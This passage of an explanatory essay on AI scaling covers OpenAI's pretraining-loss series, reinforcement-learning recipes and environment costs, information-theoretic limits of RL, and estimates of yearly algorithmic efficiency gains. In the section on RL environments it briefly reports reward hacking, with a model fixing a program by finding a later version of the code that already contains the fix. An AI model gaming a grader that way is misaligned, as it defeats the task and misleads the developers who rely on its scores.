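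GPT-4o introduced a tokeniser with a larger vocabulary, so a series that isn't corrected for the change could understate the progress made after GPT-4. For example, if the new tokeniser produced 5% fewer tokens from the test code, GPT-4's 0.91 would become 0.96 on the new scale. The change would not explain the fall in 2026, provided that OpenAI kept the same tokeniser throughout that period.

Measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token removes most of this problem. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, by Taylor and McCoy, proposes another way to adjust for it. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, has suggested using bits per byte for comparisons between companies. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base model, which had a loss of 0.819 per token, directly because the model uses OpenAI's tokeniser and Microsoft had permission to use the same test code. If a token of that code averages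 4 bytes, 0.819 is about 0.30 bits per byte.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. A small sample that happens to be hard would raise every model's loss, so it should not change the models' ranking much. It could distort the results more if it contained only a few kinds of code and some models had trained on more code of those kinds than others had.

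The choice of code matters for the same reason. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) warns against assuming that perplexity on one kind of text carries over to others. Adding more code to the training data would probably lower the loss on OpenAI's test, even if the model became no better at anything else. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

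### Has pretraining levelled off?

The series bears on an argument that began two years earlier. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were disappointed with recent large training runs. OpenAI's next big model, GPT-4.5, got a lukewarm reception in February 2025. GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The article attributed the slowdown to a chip shortage and cheaper ways of improving models, and predicted that it would be temporary.

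Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures as confirmation that pretraining never stopped working. The loss has fallen steeply since GPT-5.3. OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems that helped with the research. OpenAI plotted the losses against dates, so the chart cannot show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger runs. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute.

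The earlier part of the curve supports the sceptics to some extent. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and can do far more. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A change of tokeniser could have hidden some improvement in pretraining, but that improvement seems unlikely to account for so large a difference in ability.

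GPT-4.5 is an even clearer example of low loss without matching ability. Its loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, a much later model, yet many users found it disappointing. GPT-4.5 predicted code unusually well for its time, but Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A low loss after pretraining may indicate what later training could bring out of a model, but it does not guarantee good performance on release.

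Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor AI behaviour better. He did not specify the first limit, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal also leaves open who would verify compliance. A limit on perplexity alone would barely have distinguished GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, so the limits would have to depend largely on the other measurements.

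## Reinforcement learning, where compute produces the training data

Much of the later training that set GPT-5.2 apart from GPT-4 was reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. The model writes its own examples in this kind of training, so compute produces the data as well as processing it, whereas pretraining uses text that already exists. Developers therefore run short of good tasks and reliable checkers rather than text.

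### From attempts to an update

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. In their standard setup, each update takes four steps:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. An attempt can run to about 14,000 tokens, most of them reasoning.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the known one and gives the attempt a score of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
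3. For each problem, the program subtracts the average score of the 16 attempts from each attempt's own score. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The optimiser makes every token in an attempt with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in one with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are right. The average score is −0.5, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one −0.5. The toy model with one parameter, w, shows the effect. Let A be the right answer, and let the model choose it 25% of the time. Raising w increases the log-probability of A at a rate of 0.75 and that of B at a rate of −0.25. Multiplying each attempt's rate by its advantage and averaging over all 16 gives 0.375. With a learning rate of 1, w rises from −1.10 to −0.72, and the chance of a right answer rises from 25% to 33%. (Most recipes also divide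 the advantages by their standard deviation.)

If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and 128 attempts would raise that to 72%. Pretraining therefore has to produce a model that already succeeds occasionally before reinforcement learning can improve it.

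Most of the hardware is used to generate the attempts. Khatri and colleagues assigned 64 of the 80 chips in a typical run to generation and 16 to training, even though generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes about 6N. Generation needs more chips because a model produces its tokens one after another, which leaves the chips idle much of the time while data arrives from memory.

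### Tasks as the scarce data

Khatri's team had about 52,000 training problems. At 16 attempts each, one pass through them produces 832,000 attempts, or about 4 billion tokens of new text if an attempt averages 5,000 tokens. The next pass produces different attempts because the model has changed. Repeating a problem is therefore more useful than repeating a page of text, but only until the model has mastered the problem. The team's final recipe drops a problem once the model solves it 90% of the time, and using more compute well then requires harder problems.

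Outside mathematics, a task usually needs an environment, meaning the actions the model can take and the simulated surroundings that respond to them. The task consists of an instruction and a grader. A coding environment might contain a faulty program and the tools to edit it, with tests as the grader. An environment for office work might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with a grader that compares the model's table with a reference solution.

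In January 2026, Barber and Denain published interviews for Epoch AI with 18 people who build reinforcement learning environments or train models on them. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, and a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a product like Slack, the workplace messaging program, cost about $300,000. Developers paid four to five times as much for exclusive use.

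Compute still costs more than tasks. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training on a single task uses about $2,400 of compute, so a cheap, faulty task can waste more money than it saves. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute in 2026 was about $19 billion.

The interviewees' main worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program might find a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Builders have to test and revise a grader many times to prevent this. They also have to choose tasks of suitable difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time at the start, and one suggested replacing a task once the success rate reached about 70%.

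It was harder to find people to oversee the work than experts to write the tasks, and one founder said the biggest bottleneck was maintaining quality while expanding. Some of the interviewees sell environments, so they have a reason to stress how hard good ones are to make. But buyers complained too, and one researcher at a laboratory described many useless, buggy copies of websites.

### One bit per attempt

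Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI, 2025) that reinforcement learning gives a frontier model very little information for the compute it uses. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token gives it about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

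A pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit, however long the attempt. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the score is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The pass-or-fail result of an attempt provides an average of 1 bit of information at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.14 bits at 2%. Pretraining supplies about 30,000 bits over 10,000 tokens, while a single attempt of that length supplies at most one. Ord thinks attempts at the hardest software tasks may run to a million tokens, which would widen the ratio to 3 million to one.

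Ord accepts that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a grader can give more information by scoring partial success. He also accepts that some bits are worth more than others. Whether a program works matters more to a programmer than the exact wording of a stranger's comment on a website. He suspects that the shortage of information will make improvements narrow, with models improving more on the tasks developers chose than on everything else.

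*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that its author labels speculative, argues that each bit of information is more useful in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can produce large gains within a few hundred updates, and sometimes within ten, which pretraining cannot do. The post suggests this is because the score measures exactly what the developer wants, while most of the information in pretraining concerns words that have no bearing on success. As evidence, it notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning has a target for every token.

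That evidence is weaker than it looks, because reinforcement learning also adjusts every token in a successful attempt. But it uses the failures as well. The advantages for a problem add up to zero, so habits that appear equally often in right and wrong attempts are neither reinforced nor discouraged on average, and the net effect comes from whatever distinguishes the two. This supports the post's conclusion for a somewhat different reason. The post also agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning provides few bits. It concludes that reinforcement learning can refine a strong model but could not teach a model language from scratch, and that developers therefore first train the model on text resembling the intended tasks.

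Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on narrowness in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models by reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on other subjects. The table shows scores in percent.

| Test | Qwen3-14B before | Qwen3-14B after | Gemma-3-12B before | Gemma-3-12B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
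| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Both models improved at mathematics, but planning and tool use each improved in one model and declined in the other. Training on a narrow subject can therefore improve other skills, but not reliably.

Cheng's team also looked at whether training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 33%. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, however, the original model solved 90% and the trained one 83%. This suggests that training had made some rare but useful approaches rarer still, although the gap is only two of the competition's 30 problems. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the original model seldom solved,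 training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. About 13% of the trained model's solutions to a sample of 240 questions used a strategy that the original model had not used in 16 attempts at the same question, but more attempts might have revealed some of those strategies.

### A curve with a ceiling

Pretraining laws describe a loss that falls towards a minimum. Khatri and colleagues instead fitted a curve to the success rate, which rises towards a ceiling:

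R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R(C) is the average success rate on held-out problems after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute.
- R₀ is the success rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

If R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6 and B = 1, the fraction at C_mid is 1/2 and the success rate is 0.2 + 0.4/2 = 0.40. At nine times C_mid, the fraction is 0.9 and the success rate is 0.56. An elevenfold increase from there, to 99 times C_mid, adds less than 0.04. With B = 2, the model would reach 0.56 at three times C_mid.

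The study used over 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, including 100,000 for its longest run. Khatri's team fitted the curve to the first half of that run. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.645 and closely predicted the second half. A power law fitted to the same points had a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. The ceiling of 0.645 applies to one model, one set of problems and one maximum attempt length, so it is not a general limit on reinforcement learning.

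Several choices raised the performance ceiling, A. A larger mixture-of-experts model finished well above the 8-billion-parameter model and passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Larger batches and longer attempts, of up to 32,000 tokens, slowed progress at first but led to better final results. Two newer loss functions, CISPO and GSPO, clearly outperformed the older DAPO. Computing the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. The precision matters because one program generates the attempts and another computes the updates, and small rounding differences between them distort the updates.

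Other choices mainly affected speed. Sending each parameter update to the chips generating text as soon as it was ready cut idle time, and the model reached about the same ceiling sooner. How the loss was averaged and how the advantages were scaled also made little difference to the ceiling.

The division between ceiling and speed is less firm than this suggests. When the team reversed one choice at a time in its final recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, the ceilings barely moved, even when the choice was the loss function or the numerical precision. A choice that matters a lot in a weak recipe may matter little in a strong one that already avoids the same problem. Ceilings from three repeats of the final recipe differed from their average by up to about 0.015, so smaller effects are hard to detect.

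A developer who compares recipes in short runs can pick the wrong one. Suppose one recipe has a ceiling of 0.5 and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, and another has a ceiling of 0.6 and a C_mid of 2,000 GPU-hours, with R₀ = 0.2 and B = 1 for both. After 1,000 GPU-hours the first leads 0.35 to 0.33, but after 10,000 it trails 0.47 to 0.53.

### How far ahead the curve can predict

Many runs end before the curve visibly flattens. Meta and others have therefore used a simpler law, in which the success rate rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues compared this log-linear law with Khatri's curve. They fitted both to the first 200 updates of two runs, one on mathematics alone and one that added 5,000 coding problems. They then continued the runs to 350 updates, nearly twice the compute.

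The two laws were often almost indistinguishable within the fitted range. The worked example shows why. The success rates at half of C_mid, C_mid and twice C_mid are 0.33, 0.40 and 0.47, which lie on a straight line when plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis. Extending the line gives 0.60 at eight times C_mid, where the curve gives 0.56. At sixteen times C_mid, the line gives 0.67, which is above the ceiling.

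When training continued, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened as Khatri's curve predicts. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but less reliable for coding and planning. Khatri's team tested its forecasts on problems from the same collection as the training set, whereas Cheng's team included subjects on which the model had not trained. A developer can therefore forecast progress on the trained tasks with some confidence over a doubling of compute. Forecasts for other abilities, or for a tenfold increase, have much less support.

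### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Earlier GPT models each used about 100 times as much training compute as their predecessor. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to *Transformer*. But GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to better returns from post-training.

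Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer match a model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million, which lowers the total from $202 million to $22 million. The developer could then overtake the larger model by spending some of the savings on more post-training.

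OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, or post-trained a smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the tasks and the compute for the necessary experiments, which take longer on a large model, and was under pressure from competitors to release something. These are an outsider's inferences, since OpenAI has not published the figures, and they concern only the final training run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

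Reinforcement learning started with so little compute that expanding it added little to the total at first. If it takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point. Epoch AI expected that developers could keep expanding reinforcement learning this way for little more than another year before they again needed larger training budgets.

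In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord is more pessimistic about what those budgets would achieve. OpenAI charted how its first reasoning model, o1, scored on a mathematics competition as two kinds of compute increased. Letting the model reason with 100 times as much compute raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. Ord calculates that, at that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training compute.

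The small number of bits per attempt cannot explain the flatter curve by itself. A constant shortage of information would multiply the compute needed for every gain by the same factor, which shifts the curve sideways without flattening it. For a shortage to flatten the curve, the information per FLOP would have to fall during training, which could happen if attempts kept getting longer.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that Ord's estimate rests on a few points from early models, which OpenAI developed when it had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning. On comparable tests, performance rose more than twice as steeply with Khatri's final recipe as with an older one, and better tasks have probably helped too. The paper acknowledges that much of the benefit comes from longer reasoning, which costs money at every use, but predicts that the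 price of any given level of ability will keep falling.

Khatri's formula suggests how much the recipe and the setting could matter. If o1's scores followed such a curve from 0% to 100%, Ord's figure of 10,000 would correspond to a B of about 0.3, while Khatri's longest run had a B of 1.7. But that run was levelling off at a success rate of 0.645 on a fixed set of problems. To go further, a developer has to raise the ceiling with a larger model, longer attempts or better tasks, and nobody has published a law for how much compute that takes.

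## How much less compute the same result needs each year

Better optimisers, architectures, datasets and reinforcement-learning recipes can all reduce the compute needed for a given result. Forecasters try to combine these savings into one number, the factor by which that compute falls each year. Estimates range from barely above 1 to the hundreds.

### Effective compute

The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If an old method needs 10²³ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, the gain is 4. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain over a stated baseline. With the old method as the baseline, a run of 10²³ FLOP using the new method has an effective compute of 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

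If training compute grows 5-fold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, and 50-fold if it improves 10-fold. The table shows how quickly the difference compounds.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth over three years | Years to a thousandfold increase | Years to a thousandfold increase if training compute stays fixed |
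|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 15 | 3,375 | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 50 | 125,000 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 250 | 15.6 million | 1.3 | 1.8 |

After three years, a forecaster who assumes a 10-fold yearly gain expects 37 times as much effective compute as one who assumes a 3-fold yearly gain. All four rows fall within the 80% interval of 2 to 50 that Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave in February 2026, when his best guess was 10.

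Multiplying growth in compute by growth in efficiency makes sense only if the two count different things. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year, or about 16,000-fold over seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical blog post, argues that such figures probably involve double counting. Suppose a developer buys more chips, utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the chips wait for one another, and engineers then bring it back to 60%. The developer might record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but a forecaster who assumes constant utilisation has already counted that gain as growth in compute.

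### Estimating the rate from past models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. They then took the Chinchilla formula and let each parameter and each token become more useful over time:

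L = E + A/(N × e^(aY))^α + B/(D × e^(bY))^β

Y is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates of improvement. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates are added together. If better methods made each parameter twice as effective every 24 months and each token twice as effective every 12 months, the compute needed to reach a given loss would halve every 8 months.

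In the fitted formula, the compute needed for the same result halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a reduction of about 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Of about 90 versions of the formula tested, the ten that predicted best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months. These estimates cover only pretraining.

Extrapolating the trend over 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues were wary of this number because their data showed no gain as large as 10,000-fold. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, and they attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets. They estimate that the transformer alone gave a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Epoch AI equates this gain to nearly two years of progress at the average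 rate, and the Chinchilla correction to 8 to 16 months.

### A statistical objection

The formula assigns the same efficiency to all models published at the same time, whoever trained them. But laboratories differ in efficiency, and they decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this could bias the estimate badly.

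Suppose two laboratories release models in the same year. One trains on 2 trillion tokens with ordinary methods, and the other trains on 1 trillion with methods that make each token as useful as two. Both models reach the same loss, so an analyst who knows only the release date and the amount of data would conclude that doubling the data has no effect. The analyst would then credit the long-run fall in loss to better methods, when much of it came from larger datasets.

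The estimated rate of progress is too low if the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate was 45% a year, but the estimate was 93% when better methods tended to go with smaller datasets and 16.5% when they tended to go with larger ones. Whitfill warns against taking these exact numbers seriously, since they depend on how much the laboratories differ.

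One hint about which case applies is that Ho's fit gave a data exponent of about 0.04, whereas controlled experiments, including the corrected Chinchilla fit, give about 0.37. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so it might be nine times too high. If so, the halving time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months.

The ninefold figure is probably an exaggeration. Ho and colleagues left the irreducible loss out of their main formula, and Barkeshli's team found that this alone can lower an exponent by more than half. But the omission also shrinks the measured effect of time on loss in the same proportion. The rate of progress is the ratio of that effect to the exponent, so it hardly changes, and Ho's team reports that putting the term back made no practical difference to the halving time. Whitfill, too, calls the ninefold figure a first pass. The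 objection still stands, because nobody knows how much more or less data laboratories with better methods chose to train on.

In his article of February 2026, Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He still expects gains of several-fold a year, partly because quite different estimation methods give gains of that size. He also cites a direct comparison in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU with the same training compute, which implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. His guess of 10-fold is higher because it includes post-training, for which there is too little public data to fit a trend.

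### Catching up and moving the frontier

The highest estimates measure a different quantity, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of ability falls once somebody has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates this rate. It is a post by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

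The researcher used the scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several levels on the index, the researcher kept only the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the slopes gave 57-fold, which the researcher rounded to 60 in the title.

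The rates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. The highest rate is for the level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, according to outside estimates. Methods did not improve that much in a week. Excluding this level would lower the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold but barely change the median, so the median is the safer figure.

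In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that such a wide spread shows the method is unreliable. The researcher agreed that no single number deserves much confidence and gave an overall guess of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. A simpler comparison also points to fast progress. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a rate of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so the extra compute needed each time someone uses it offsets part of the saving in training.

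Matching an existing result is easier than reaching it first, partly because of distillation, which trains one model to copy another. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of the ability of Google's language model BERT and took about 3% as much compute to train. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to exist before DistilBERT could copy it. Later developers also know that the result is achievable, and often know roughly how to achieve it.

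Suppose a leading developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP to reach a new level of ability, and a year later a smaller company reaches it with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by training on the leader's outputs. The compute needed to catch up is 20 times smaller, but the leader's next run does not become 20 times as effective, because no better model exists for it to learn from. The catch-up rate is therefore right for estimating how soon an ability will spread to developers with small budgets, but using it to calculate effective compute at the frontier will probably overestimate the growth.

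Measuring progress at the frontier requires knowing how much compute the methods of 2023 would have needed to match the best models of 2025. Nobody has trained a model that good with 2023 methods, so researchers have to extrapolate from small models.

### Savings that grow with scale

If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, it would have improved about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two designs don't seem different enough to explain that. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find the source of the gains. This also avoids Whitfill's problem, because the researchers decide how much compute each method gets.

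One study started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's computation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| A newer way of encoding each token's position | 1.44 |
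| A newer activation function (the non-linear step in each layer) | 1.17 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

The combined gain from several components can be smaller than the product of their separate gains. The team also restored several older components at once to approximate the 2017 transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold difference, but the measured difference was 1.33-fold. Some components may look important in a modern design only because its other parts rely on them.

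The team then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the type of recurrent network that many language models used before it. They trained both at a range of sizes and fitted a power law to the loss above an assumed minimum of 1.9:

transformer: excess loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's advantage depends on scale because the exponents differ. Setting the two losses equal shows that the advantage grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so each tenfold increase in C almost doubles the advantage. To reach an excess loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. The advantage from most of the other changes did not grow with scale in this way. The modern and 2017-style transformers had nearly equal exponents (0.093 and 0.089), and AdamW's advantage over SGD stayed about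 the same.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers improves compute efficiency 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. Together these make about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. Because the gains multiply, their shares of the total are naturally measured by logarithms. The transformer accounts for 72% and the Chinchilla correction for 16%, so 88% comes from two changes whose value grows with scale.

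This is a very long extrapolation, since the largest runs used between 10¹⁷ and 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND formula, about 100,000 times less than the budget in question. If the true gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold with the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, or from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold with the fitted coefficients held fixed instead. An earlier version of the work by Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 6,930-fold, twice the present figure.

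The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings for the larger LSTMs might narrow the gap between the exponents, which would cut the extrapolated gain sharply. The broad finding is more secure than the total, because the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress in every variation that the team tried.

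### Why the baseline matters

When a saving grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a new architecture is 10 times as efficient as the old one in a small run and 40 times as efficient in a large one. A developer adopts it for small runs in 2020 and scales up to large runs by 2024, changing nothing else. Efficiency has then improved 4-fold since 2020 relative to the old architecture, but not at all relative to the developer's own 2020 model.

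Gundlach and colleagues show that measured efficiency growth depends on the baseline. For a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing compute, efficiency grew by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stayed at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary dense transformers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses the same reasoning to argue that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact. It suggests that, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning algorithm improved training efficiency less than 10-fold between 2018 and early 2026, or around 30% a year. The author had no experience of training language models and offered the figure as an impression.

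Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) estimates how fast efficiency would have improved if compute had stopped growing. Based on the earlier version of Gundlach's figures, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, doubling about every 7 months. For runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, so progress since its adoption would look much slower still.

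Gundlach's team may even have understated the role of scale, since it counted mixture-of-experts as a constant 2-fold gain. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP.

These results suggest that efficiency would improve more slowly if training runs stopped growing, and that a legal cap on their size would stay effective for longer than a 3-fold yearly gain implies. However, Forethought notes that larger runs may make undiscovered methods worthwhile, as they did the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM was modest at small scale. If the stock of useful ideas changes with scale, past rates of improvement are a poor guide to future ones, which could be faster or slower.

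### Better data or better models?

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments all used the same web text, so they could not detect any gain from better data. The estimate by Ho and colleagues includes such gains, but their method cannot separate them from gains due to better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer datasets could matter more than they had assumed, and cite work by Patel and Han published in September 2026.

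For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a published training recipe and a public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit) to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of the two at budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the same tokeniser throughout and looking for the best model size at each budget. Because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, they compared the models' average scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. They then calculated how much less compute the newer recipe or dataset needed to match an older one's score.

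At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the change in data gave a 12.0-fold gain and the change in recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a log scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain. The yearly gains are 1.51-fold for data and 1.24-fold for models.

Changing the model and the data together reduced the compute needed 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44-fold, so they overstate the combined gain, as in Gundlach's experiments. This fits poorly with Patel and Han's view that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. They base that view on the scores at a slightly smaller budget, where the sum of a model effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation.

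The small scale of the experiment probably favours improvements in data over changes to models. Microsoft AI's main pretraining phase used about 600,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. A small model has less capacity to spare for poor text than a large one, which fits the earlier finding that the best filter discards less text as compute grows. Many changes to models, by contrast, help more in large runs. Some keep very large runs stable or reduce the compute that long contexts need, and a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP gains little from either. Patel and Han themselves suggest that research on models has been valuable mainly for making larger amounts of compute usable.

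The choice of years also matters. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison starts after the largest gain in Gundlach's account, and OLMo-2 does not use mixture-of-experts. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Gundlach's covers the years from 2012, holds the data fixed and measures loss, while the GPT-2 to OLMo-2 comparison starts in 2019, varies the data and measures test scores.

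The choice of tests is another reason for caution. Developers of recent datasets often filter web pages with a classifier trained to recognise text that raises scores, and the text they keep may resemble the tests. As the earlier experiment on selecting web pages showed, such text can raise scores on the tests it matches while lowering them on others. In Patel and Han's results, the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did worse than the older OpenWebText, as one would expect if training on a particular kind of English prose raises scores on these tests. The datasets might rank differently on tests of programming.

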